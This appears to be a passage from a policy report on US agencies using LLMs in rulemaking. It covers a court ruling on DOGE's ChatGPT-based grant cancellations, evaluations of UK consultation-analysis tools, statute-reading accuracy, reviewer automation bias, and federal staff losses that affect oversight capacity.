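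The plaintiffs could prove this only because they obtained the kind of evidence that the 1941 *Morgan* decision normally keeps from challengers. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and question witnesses. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed the use of ChatGPT.

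The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her as writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument." Ascher reports that she held the classifications to be "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had repeatedly used ChatGPT's answers to justify cancellations.

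### What the ruling means for regulations

McMahon did not decide whether using ChatGPT in this way was arbitrary and capricious. The plaintiffs had also sued under the APA, but they won everything they needed on other grounds, and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear APA claims about cancelled grants. She therefore did not apply *State Farm* or the rules on models to an LLM's output. Her First Amendment ruling is also of limited use for challenging regulations, because most regulations do not single out anyone's speech.

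The facts were also unusually bad for the government because DOGE, an outside body, overruled the head of an agency in writing. At DOT, the department's own general counsel pushed to draft rules with Gemini. If the transportation secretary agrees with what Gemini produces and signs it, nobody has taken the decision from him, and challengers would have to argue that he gave it up willingly.

McMahon's answer to the ChatGPT defence makes that argument harder to sustain in one way. Government lawyers may in future quote her to argue that an LLM is only an instrument of the people who use it, so its output is the agency's own work and the agency delegated nothing. An agency that argues this must also defend any citations the LLM invented. But McMahon was deciding whether the government could escape blame for what ChatGPT wrote, and people can be to blame for a document they never thought about.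 The fig leaf passage deals with the separate question of who made the decision, and there she considered what people had actually done, not only who had signed.

Her handling of the record may prove more useful to people who challenge regulations. Judges reviewing a rule under the APA must look at everything the agency considered, directly or indirectly, and she treated the selection criteria and the use of AI as part of that. A challenger could argue that the prompts behind a repeal belong in its record too. But agencies usually keep internal drafts out of the record as private deliberations, and they would probably say the same of chatbot conversations.

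Former federal officials see a real risk that courts will overturn rules made with AI, Lee reported in August 2026. They expect challengers to argue that such rules violate the APA's requirement of reasoned decisions, because it is generally impossible to tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Their prediction concerns the claim McMahon left undecided. The argument is more convincing for a rule that depends on an LLM's classifications than for one whose reasons a judge can check line by line.

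Her order permanently bars the government from giving the cancellations any effect, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, though it does not require NEH to pay the grants immediately. The case is now on appeal to the Second Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the question there as whether the cancellations violated equal protection. For rulemaking, the appeals court's view of DOGE's authority would matter more. If the court upholds that part of the ruling, challengers will have an appellate precedent that an authorised official's name on a document does not prove that the official made the decision.

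## How often the tools err and whether reviewers notice

Courts rarely ask how an official arrived at a rule, so an agency's own staff have to catch most of the mistakes an AI tool makes. The rate at which those mistakes reach the final rule is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that reviewers miss. That share can rise as the tool becomes more accurate, so better models may reduce the mistakes in final rules by less than their lower error rates suggest.

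Suppose, as a made-up example, that a tool assesses 1,000 sections of regulations and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the mistakes are obvious, such as a citation to a statute that does not exist, and reviewers catch them all. The other 40 are subtle, such as a plausible misreading of an exception, and reviewers catch only 10. As a result, 30 of the 100 mistakes reach the final rule.

Suppose a better model stops making the obvious mistakes, so its error rate falls from 10% to 4%, or from 100 errors to 40. The remaining errors are subtle, and reviewers miss thirty of them, the same number as before. The share they miss has risen from 30% to 75% even though they are as careful as they were, and the rule is no better because it still contains thirty errors.

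Reviewers may well become less careful too. They used to find seventy errors in 1,000 sections and now they find ten, so they have less reason to expect one in the next. In laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of the weapons when weapons are rare. If the reviewers missed 90% of the forty errors, 36 would get through, and the final rule would contain more errors than it did with the less accurate tool.

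The number of mistakes a tool makes limits this effect. A tool that makes ten mistakes in 1,000 sections cannot add more than ten to the rule, however little the reviewers read. Reviewers' vigilance would therefore matter much less with a very accurate tool, though even a 1% error rate on the 100,000 deletions DOGE wanted would mean 1,000 mistaken deletions.

### Sorting comments

Some of the most detailed measurements come from the UK, where departments run about 600 public consultations a year. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. Consult lists the common themes in the answers to a question, and policy staff edit the list. An LLM then labels each response with the themes that appear in it, and reviewers can correct the labels.

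The evaluations score these labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepts) and recall (the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and the tool finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. An average F1 of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the tool mislabels one response in five.

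*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool scored 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses. That is slightly worse than two human reviewers did in an earlier evaluation, when they scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical labels 62% of the time.

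Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes than on individual labels, because policy staff mostly want to know which concerns came up most often. A theme's place in Consult's ranking differed from its place in the reviewers' ranking by less than one on average for four of the six questions, and by slightly more for the other two. But four questions had one theme that moved four or five places. On the question used as an example, Consult and the reviewers agreed on the top three themes but disagreed about which came first. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for another, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

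Consult did much worse at flagging points that were not on its list of themes. It applied the label "Other", meant for responses that raised something new, 47 times, while reviewers applied it 793 times. The reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake or to record a negative tone, so the real gap is smaller. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it, which suggests that the tool had identified many of these points but then merged them into other themes.

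This result matters more to an American agency than the 0.76, because the agency must answer every significant comment, even if only one person makes it. If a tool ranks the most common objections perfectly but misses a significant one that is rare, the agency could still be sued for not answering it.

The largest test covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 for agreement with each other. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, which suggests that the list of themes had few large gaps in this consultation. The evaluation concludes that Consult labels responses at least as well as a human process does.

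Every reviewer saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which weakens that conclusion. Suppose two reviewers start from the tool's labels and each independently changes those on a quarter of the responses. Each reviewer then agrees exactly with the tool on 75% of responses, but the two agree with each other only on the 56% that neither changed, plus any that both changed in the same way. The tool will usually agree more with each reviewer than the reviewers agree with each other, simply because both started from its labels. Policy staff also revised the themes between the two phases of the test, so 0.816 and 0.710 come from different lists of themes.

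A third Consult test, on responses to a review of the water industry, raises a similar problem. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government announcement, gives scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for the tool and 0.74 for two groups of people compared with each other. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), the tool agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages are not a fair comparison, because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

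The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool, built on Google's Gemini models, that runs several analyses and keeps the labels most of them agree on. For part of the evaluation, people coded about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's work. The tool scored 0.75 overall and between 0.62 and 0.90 on individual questions. When it had to list the themes by itself, it found 124 of the 165 that people had identified. Only half of its themes matched one of theirs, though some of the rest may have been real points that the human coders had overlooked.

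These two kinds of error add up, because a tool cannot assign a theme that it failed to list. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by John Francis and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs listed the themes and assigned them, and scored at most 0.45 against a fully human analysis. Newer models have presumably improved on that. In both UK tools, policy staff correct the list of themes before the labelling starts, which stops errors in the list from spreading to the labels.

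An agency could do much less checking if the model's output showed which labels were likely to be wrong. The department looked for such a signal in the probabilities that the model assigns to each word it produces. Those probabilities were close to 100% for every label the department tested, including labels that reviewers thought were wrong. Staff therefore could not use them to pick out the doubtful responses.

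Neither department found signs that its tool treated groups of people differently. Consult scored 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. The transport department compared results by age, gender, ethnicity, disability, education and first language on three questions and found no differences large enough to matter. But it had recruited the respondents through an online research site, and only 11 of them were 70 or older.

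These scores are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the CDC's tool or the one the EPA is planning. Labelling a comment as for or against a proposal, as the CDC's model does, should be easier than finding several themes in it. But UK consultation answers are short, and even those that took benefits reviewers more than a minute to check averaged 70 words. A trade association's comment on a US rule can run to dozens of pages of legal and economic argument, and a tool could label its topic correctly while missing the one paragraph the agency has to answer.

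### AI-written campaigns

Responses from organised campaigns are hard to sort, even for people. A third-party website sent the benefits consultation a batch of responses, and the Incubator for AI tested Consult on them separately. The tool scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The evaluation calls the results encouraging but does not explain why the score almost doubled. Staff may have improved the themes between rounds, or the second round's reviewers may have accepted more of Consult's output.

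AI makes such campaigns cheaper and harder to recognise. Skerry cited the flood of comments against phasing out gas appliances in Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace more than 20,000 of the comments to CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had industry ties, according to Canary Media, took credit for the campaign.

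The district's board rejected the plan seven to five in June 2025, so one switched vote would have produced a tie. Nobody has shown that the comments changed any votes, although a district spokesperson called their number unusually high. It is also unclear how many of the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. Environmental and health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake. A resident who uses an AI platform to express a sincere opinion has done nothing wrong, and sorting software cannot tell from the text whether a comment came from such a resident or was sent in the name of an invented one.

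Even if Consult labelled all 20,000 comments correctly, its dashboard would show the campaign's argument as the leading concern. The Department for Transport tells staff not to treat such counts as public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. It also tells them to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, but that wording would still present a well-funded campaign's argument as the dominant view.

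Mass comment campaigns also weaken the random samples that agencies use to check a tool. If an agency receives 200 independent comments and 20,000 from a campaign, a sample of 500 will contain about five of the independent ones. Staff could honestly report that the tool's themes covered everything in the sample, even if it had missed points in the other independent comments. Software can group form letters by their matching text and set them aside, but a campaign can use an LLM to word each message differently. Staff could instead sort comments by how they arrived, or sample the known organisations separately. The transport department's tool can already produce separate themes for organisations and members of the public.

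US law partly protects agencies from mass comment campaigns, because they do not have to count comments as votes. If 20,000 comments make the same argument, an agency only has to answer it once. The greater danger is that an agency with so many comments to read will trust an AI summary that nobody has time to check.

### Reading statutes

Much less evidence exists on how well the tools read statutes, although DOGE's deletions depended on that reading. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US regulations* repeats a HUD employee's statement to The Washington Post that the tool made several errors, but this doesn't give an error rate. Several errors could be a good result across 1,083 sections but a bad one if the employee had checked only twenty.

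The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, has published a test of a similar task. It used an LLM to build a database that links federal regulations to the statutes they cite as authority. *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0* (McLaughlin and Scacchi, 2025) explains that the model labels each statute as a specific instruction to regulate or a general grant of power. The model also classifies the statute by whether it mandates the regulation, authorises it, merely relates to it or is unrelated.

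Gemini 2.0 Flash was chosen because it was cheap and 94% accurate on a test set of 18 statutes. The blog post *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* repeats the accuracy figure without giving the size of the test. Seventeen right answers out of 18 would be 94%, but with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. The database it labeled holds more than 56,000 links between regulations and statutes, so the number of wrong labels could be in the hundreds or as high as 15,000.

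Two competing models scored 85% and 91%, but no whole number of statutes out of 18 gives either figure. The scores may be averages over several runs or prompts, but McLaughlin and Scacchi do not say so. A 2026 model would probably read statutes better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, but this test could hardly show it, because a score of 17 out of 18 leaves room for only one more correct answer.

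The 94% figure also applies to the easier of the two judgments, whether a statute gives a specific instruction or a general grant, which can be made by reading that statute alone. Deciding whether a statute mandates or authorises a particular regulation is harder because it means comparing two texts. This second judgment is close to the one SweetREX made under "Statutorily Required," and the working paper describes no accuracy test for it. The paper says only that its authors checked every case in which the model found no delegation of power at all.

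Another way to check the database is to read its totals. The blog post lists section 42 of the tax code as the most cited specific delegation, with 11,110 citations. Section 42 creates a tax credit for low-income housing, which seems unlikely to account for about a fifth of all the links, especially since the database leaves out the main body of income tax regulations. The program may have confused section 42 with Title 42 of the US Code, which covers public health and welfare and which agencies cite constantly. That is a guess, and any fault may lie in the ordinary software that extracts citations rather than in the LLM. Either way, two people who know the data well did not catch an odd figure.

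McLaughlin and Scacchi also acknowledge that the database omits authority that comes from executive orders or that agencies cite only by a public law number, and that it cannot handle citations ending in "et seq." ("and the following sections"). As a result, the tool will sometimes report that a regulation lacks support because it did not search the text that supports it. A few thousand such mistakes may not matter to a researcher studying broad patterns. But the post also recommends the database for finding regulations that "may be unconstitutional or illegal", and for that purpose somebody must check each result before an agency acts on it.

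### What reviewers catch

Before LLMs reached government offices, research on automation bias mostly tested officials with simple scores and predictions. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

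In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made them more wary.

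The result is good evidence that officials do not automatically trust a computer's output. It does not show that they catch errors, because people can also rely too much on experts. The participants saw only a prediction. An LLM also provides an argument, and a reviewer may find a well-written argument harder to dismiss than a number.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is more pessimistic. Green compared what 41 policies ask of the people overseeing government algorithms with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed tools look safe while shifting the blame for their mistakes to the staff who use them. Much of his evidence concerned tools that score defendants or benefit claimants. The two works are compatible, since officials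 can treat software and human experts alike and still be poor at catching the mistakes of either.

The UK evaluations are newer and use LLMs, but they were designed to measure the tools, not the reviewers. None describes planting known errors to see whether reviewers would notice them. The closest to such a test is a comparison of two sets of results from the transport department's tool.

| | People coded without seeing the tool's labels | People corrected the tool's labels |
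|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on each label, present or absent | 93% | 98% |

People who hadn't seen the tool's answers disagreed with 7% of its decisions, while people who saw them first changed only 2%. If the tool had performed equally well both times, reviewers would have let through about five of every seven labels that an independent coder would have disputed. The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk that a first answer pulls later judgments towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

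But 71% is probably too high as an estimate of missed errors. The two columns come from different consultations, and the department upgraded its models over the course of them. Crowd workers did some of the independent coding, while the reviewers in the second column were professional social researchers. Many labels are also matters of opinion, so accepting a defensible one doesn't count as missing an error.

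The difference in the precision row is harder to dismiss. Independent coders would have left out 29% of the labels that the tool assigned, but reviewers who saw those labels removed only 4%. Recall barely differed. Consult's reviewers likewise added themes about twice as often as they removed them in the Scottish test, and about three times as often in the benefits test. The Incubator for AI takes this to mean that reviewers are more inclined than the tool to include a theme. Another possibility is that reviewers readily notice a theme the tool left out, but look for reasons why a theme it assigned might be right.

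That pattern would be a problem for SweetREX. The tool marks sections for deletion and explains why, so a reviewer who disagrees has to reject an existing label, a kind of correction the UK reviewers seldom made.

Reviewers worked quickly, with a median check of 19 seconds in the benefits test and 23 seconds in the Scottish test. According to the evaluations, they spent longer on long responses and on those they changed, so they were not simply clicking through. Even so, two benefits reviewers who checked the same response chose identical labels only 65% of the time. If every response had one right set of labels, at least one reviewer was wrong in the other 35% of cases.

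At 19 seconds each, checking 100,000 comments would take about 530 hours, but DOGE's plan gave lawyers 12 minutes per section for the whole comment stage. MLex reports that the water review received more than 50,000 responses and that experts spent 22 hours checking. If 22 hours was the total, they could have checked about 4,000 responses at 19 seconds each, which would have left the tool's labels on the rest unchecked.

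That may be reasonable for counting themes, since scattered mistakes tend to even out in a large total. The Department for Transport goes further by making a formal check of the labels optional, partly because it reports confidence intervals with its results. These intervals estimate how much the totals would vary with a different sample of responses. They do not account for the chance that the model mislabelled responses, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the labels are right. The department's users seem to have sensed this problem, and one asked for a description of the tool's weaknesses so that reviewers would know where to look.

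### Defaults and the cost of disagreeing

In a presentation quoted by FedScoop, DOGE told HUD that SweetREX would leave HUD's programme staff in control "every step of the way". This was formally true, because staff could reject any recommendation and no rule limited how many. But their discretion still depended on how much time and effort each rejection took.

A hypothetical reviewer has 30 sections to finish in a working day of seven and a half hours. Agreeing with the tool takes five minutes, and disagreeing takes thirty, because the reviewer has to read the statute and write an explanation. Agreeing on all 30 sections would take two and a half hours. Each disagreement adds 25 minutes, so the reviewer has time for twelve. The reviewer can disagree a thirteenth time only by working late or skimming another section.

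SweetREX's form asked for a longer explanation to save a section than to delete one, so even a reviewer who distrusts AI would let some of its mistakes through. If the tool recommends deleting thirty sections and is wrong about twenty, an honest reviewer who has time to save only twelve will let the other eight be deleted. A manager who looked only at the spreadsheet would see eighteen agreements and could conclude that the tool was right 60% of the time, when it was right about only a third of the sections.

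The default also affects which errors reviewers look for. If reviewers must give reasons only for keeping a section, they will spend most of their effort on sections they already think are worth defending. An obscure provision that no one at the agency defends will get only a cursory review. Silver's loan officer rule could easily be one of these provisions.

Time pressure and defaults make each other worse. A reviewer with plenty of time can reject every bad recommendation, whatever the form asks for. A hurried reviewer will make mistakes, and a default shifts them towards whatever the tool recommends, when they would otherwise go in both directions. A manager who counts finished sections adds to the time pressure without giving an order that anybody could challenge.

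Consult's default is less one-sided than SweetREX's. It presents its labels as ticked boxes, so adding a theme takes about as much effort as removing one. The form still favours the tool's answer, because accepting it takes one click, but it does not favour any particular policy.

The transport department required more of the staff who reviewed its tool's list of themes. They had to read a random sample of responses themselves and write a comment justifying every theme on the final list, including those they left unchanged, so agreeing with the tool also took some work. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, or roughly a minute and a half each, compared with about 20 seconds for checking Consult's labels. They still changed little, and the tool had already found 90% of the themes on the final lists. That figure is more convincing than it would be if reviewers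 had only needed to click an AGREE button, because they had to give a reason for each theme.

### From single cases to whole rules

Most of this evidence concerns people who judge one item at a time and start with a suggested answer. SweetREX's spreadsheet and comment-sorting tools work the same way, so the findings probably apply to them fairly well. Drafting is different because a lawyer who receives a 200-page preamble has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and the worst mistake may be leaving out an alternative. Consult's poor record with "Other" suggests that LLMs are weak at noticing omissions, and a reviewer who has only the draft has nothing to compare it with.

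More people read a regulation than read a decision on one person's benefits. A regulation may go through the agency's lawyers, OIRA, other agencies and the public before it takes effect. If three readers each missed 30% of the errors independently, 2.7% would remain. But later readers are likely to miss the same subtle errors as the first. If the first reader still missed 30%, and the second and third each missed 80% of the errors left by the reader before them, 19% would remain. Later readers help most when they know things the agency's staff don't, which is a good reason not to skip public comment on repeals that began with an AI recommendation.

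Errors in regulations are also harder to notice than errors in individual cases. Somebody who wrongly loses a benefit usually learns of the decision and can appeal, but people who lose the protection of a safety rule may never hear that it existed. One mislabeled comment out of 50,000 hardly changes the totals, while a wrong number in a regulation applies to everybody the regulation covers and may go unnoticed for years, until an accident or lawsuit reveals it. Rule writers therefore get much less feedback than caseworkers and have less chance to learn which of the tool's answers to distrust.

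The multiplication at the start of this section works only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a citation is real, what a statute says or which category a comment belongs in. When a reviewer accepts the tool's answer on a policy judgment, such as whether a section unduly burdens small businesses, nobody can count that as an error. An agency could therefore report an error rate near zero even if its staff left every policy choice to the model.

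## Whether agencies have the staff to check the work

Federal agencies have far fewer employees than they had in 2024. Supporters of AI drafting see this shortage as a reason to use AI, while critics doubt that the remaining employees can check what it produces. Good figures exist on how many employees have left, but much less is known about how long a proper check takes, so any estimate of the staff an agency needs is partly guesswork.

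### Who has left

In September 2026 the government had 258,108 fewer employees than when Trump took office, according to *Workforce Changes* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Some Defense Department units had not yet sent complete data. Several agencies that write many regulations shrank far more than average between December 2024 and January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which covers 22 large agencies.

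| Agency | Staff, Dec 2024 | Staff, Jan 2026 | Change | Left | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30.5% | 2,997 | 217 |
| EPA | 16,990 | 12,956 | −23.7% | 4,463 | 429 |
| Labor | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23.1% | 3,679 | 285 |
| Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% | 21,438 | 2,884 |
| DOT | 57,462 | 53,107 | −7.6% | 8,812 | 4,097 |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 377,722 | 127,360 |

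HUD hired one person for every 14 who left. In January 2026, ProPublica put DOT's net loss at nearly 4,000 people. Most of DOT's staff work for the Federal Aviation Administration, which shrank by only 3.3% from September 2024, according to the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, so the rest of the department must have lost a much larger share.

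These totals include everyone from air traffic controllers to payroll clerks. The figures for lawyers are a better guide to rule writing, though most federal lawyers do other work. The government employed about 37,000 civilian lawyers at the end of March 2026, 17% fewer than at the end of 2024, according to a New York Times analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). More than 10,000 had left and about 3,200 had joined. HUD and the CFPB, the two agencies where DOGE claimed to have used its tool, each lost a larger share of their lawyers than the Justice Department did. The CFPB's whole staff fell from 1,752 to 1,248 during 2025, according to DeSilver's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026).

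To address the shortage, OPM opened an online portal to recruit lawyers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Launches Attorney Recruiting Effort After Thousands Exited* (2026). But Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, calculates from OPM's data that lawyers are still quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025, even though departures across the government are back to about normal.

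In 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal government, 14% of those employed at the end of 2024, according to a count by the journal Science quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. DeSilver's figures imply that about 15% of all federal employees left that year, so scientists were no more likely to leave than other employees. But scientists take longer to replace, and the EPA was among the three agencies that lost the highest share of their PhDs, according to The Wildlife Society's *Discovering the impacts of brain drain and disinvestment*.

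The evidence on economists is more limited. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Posts Economist Jobs, Even as Federal Workforce Shrinks* reports that the Labor Department's benefits agency advertised for several economists, partly to analyse regulatory policy, after the department's workforce had shrunk by about 14%.

About 141,000 federal employees took deferred resignation, a 2025 offer of months of paid leave to people who agreed to quit. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, describes an analysis that found agencies had refilled 20,600 of those jobs. OPM disputed the findings, saying that around 85% of the people who left had not been replaced. The two figures agree, since 20,600 is about 15% of 141,000. OPM was presumably defending the cuts, but that many unfilled jobs is worrying for an office that has to check AI drafts.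 Akram (2026) argues in a commentary, *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, that the cuts changed the expertise available to the government as well as its size.

### The hours a check takes

An agency can check an AI draft properly only if its reviewers have enough time, know the subject, understand AI to some degree, and have enough job security to disagree with their leaders.

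DOGE claimed in its slides that decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations were made in under two weeks, a figure TechSpot also reports. If a reviewer spent 12 minutes on each section, long enough to read it, the tool's explanation and perhaps one provision of a statute, the job would take about 217 hours, or two weeks for three people working full-time. With three hours per section, a reviewer could also read the original preamble, look for other rules that refer to the section, and ask somebody who runs the programme. That would take about 3,250 hours, or two weeks for 41 people. Both review times are assumptions.

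HUD had 7,859 employees in June 2025, so 41 people would have been about one in every 190, and headcount alone did not rule out a three-hour check. But HUD would have needed 41 people with the relevant expertise, and a lawyer who knows mortgage insurance may be little help with public housing. The reviewer guide in the *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* papers told staff that DOGE would go over their changes with them, "and at times, with one or more attorneys when they are available." Under that plan, some disagreements about what a statute requires might never reach a lawyer. HUD lost more than 2,200 employees between June 2025 and January 2026.

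Across the whole government, spending three hours on each of DOGE's 100,000 planned deletions would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year. Checking the sections that the tool would keep might double that. Either number is small for a government with two million employees, which suggests that it had enough staff for careful review. But by DOGE's account, Trump had given agencies only 60 days to list their deletions, and DOGE pitched its tool as a way to meet that deadline. Doing the same 300,000 hours of work in 60 days would have taken more than 800 people, so the deadline created much of the staff shortage. Three hours is also too little for a contested provision like Silver's loan officer rule.

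DOGE allowed far less time for public comments. Its slides list 12 minutes, which comes to about 0.007 seconds per comment if divided equally among 100,000 comments. The 12 minutes and the 100,000 comments are both DOGE's figures, but the time is an average per section, so the result holds only for a rule that repeals a single section. A rule that repealed 50 sections would allow about a third of a second per comment. A rule would have to repeal about 2,600 sections to allow 19 seconds per comment, the median time that Consult's British reviewers spent on each response about disability benefits.

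Lawyers would have read the software's groups of arguments rather than every comment. Assuming there were 20 groups, 12 minutes would allow 36 seconds for each. A lawyer could read a short summary in that time, but not enough of the underlying comments to check whether the summary was fair.

The British figure comes from a live trial in a government department, whereas DOGE's hours were estimates in a sales presentation. At the median of 19 seconds each, the 87,738 responses in that trial would take about 460 hours to check, or less than four hours for each of the 125 reviewers. The real total was probably higher, because the median doesn't reflect the extra time that long responses take. Even so, an agency that can borrow 125 people for a day can feasibly check every label in a large consultation.

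The 19 seconds covers only checking, not the time policy staff spent correcting the list of themes, so it is not enough to calculate the net saving from using Consult. American comments would also take longer to check than short survey answers. If each took five minutes, also an assumption, checking 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work for one person.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that people's capacity to review should be the "rate-limiting factor" in how much an agency uses LLMs. For example, an office of ten reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for checking could check 100 sections a week at three hours per section. If three reviewers left, roughly HUD's rate of staff loss, the office should cut its output to 70 sections. If managers still expected 100, each section would get about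 two hours of review instead of three, and the office's standards could fall without anyone announcing it.

### What extra hours cannot supply

Reviewers with little background in a subject often miss what a draft leaves out, even when they have plenty of time to check what it contains. Somebody new to mortgage law could confirm every citation in a repeal of the loan officer rule without realising that a stricter statute would replace it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told ProPublica that the loss of subject experts made DOT's plan especially problematic. Some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience, which a new hire cannot learn from a manual.

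AI could recover some of the knowledge agencies have lost. An LLM that searches thirty years of preambles and internal memos might find the reason an earlier rule failed, which a retired engineer would have remembered. This works only if somebody wrote the reason down and the new employee knows enough to ask.

The shortage of AI skills is harder to measure. The government lost 13,986 information technology managers in 2025, according to DeSilver, but most of them probably ran networks and databases and had never tested a language model. At DOT, Horton and his successor were both acting chief AI officers.

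DOGE's material for HUD shows why an agency needs staff who can evaluate software. One chart compared "DOGE ai" with "Other ai" on 13 features, including "Conducts long form analysis without crashing." It gave DOGE's tool a yes and the other AI a no on every feature, without identifying the other AI or describing any test. On another slide, DOGE promised that the tool's flags would "protect you in court." Anyone who had evaluated software would have asked which model DOGE was using, what HUD could test it on and how often it was wrong. Staff who don't know to ask these questions will tend to correct a draft's grammar and trust its account of the law.

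Three people at DOT's Gemini demonstration recalled that the presenter did not seem very concerned about hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs sometimes generate. Staff would be responsible for catching errors. At an AI summit in January 2026, Justin Ubert, who oversees cybersecurity at DOT's transit agency, said that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that humans would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions." That might work one day for well-tested systems, but the monitors would need to know far more about AI than a proofreader does.

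Reviewers who have the time and the knowledge may still select AGREE if they think they could lose their jobs for disagreeing. GAO found that agencies dismissed almost 6,700 employees during probationary or trial periods in 2025 and laid off more than 6,300 in formal reductions in force. Each group made up only about 2% of departures, while 83% of the people who left had resigned or retired, but a small number of dismissals can make many people cautious.

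SweetREX's form asked for the email address of the employee responsible for the feedback on each section. This is ordinarily good practice, since a manager may need to ask why somebody kept a rule, but in an office that is shedding staff, leaders can also use the addresses to identify who objected. The guide allowed reviewers to recommend rewriting a section instead of deleting it, but only "as a last resort." A high rate of agreement with the tool would therefore be weak evidence that the tool was right, though none of this proves that HUD's staff held back.

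Resignations can make this worse even if no one is threatened. The New York Times attributes some of the lawyers' departures to objections to Trump's policies. If the people most willing to object leave first, those who remain will agree with leadership more often, whatever the quality of the drafts. Leaders are entitled to overrule lawyers who oppose deregulation on policy grounds. But there is a danger that staff will also keep quiet about clear mistakes of law or fact, which even supporters of deregulation would want to catch before a court does.

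These shortages need different remedies. An agency can teach staff the basics of testing an LLM in weeks and, if it has the money, hire more reviewers within months. Subject knowledge takes years to build. A larger budget would do little for job security, which depends on the law and on how leaders have treated staff who disagreed.

### Learning to review by drafting

Ascher warns that relying on LLMs for intellectual work, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, might erode the analytical skills of agency staff. He quotes Dooling: "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Dooling's point is about the quality of today's rule, but the lost practice could also affect who is able to review a rule in ten years. Senior rule writers presumably learned to spot weak arguments by writing some of their own and having a colleague criticize them.

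In a hypothetical office of ten senior reviewers, two retire every year, and a junior lawyer needs five years of drafting experience to replace one. If an LLM takes over the drafting now, the next few people promoted will have had most of the usual practice, and nobody will notice a difference. After five years, new reviewers will have had none, and after ten years nobody in the office will have had any. By then the agency will have organised its work around AI drafts and will find it hard to go back.

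This delay makes trials of human oversight harder to interpret. Reviewers in a 2026 trial learned the job before LLMs, so even if they catch most errors, the result may not predict how well reviewers will do in 2036.

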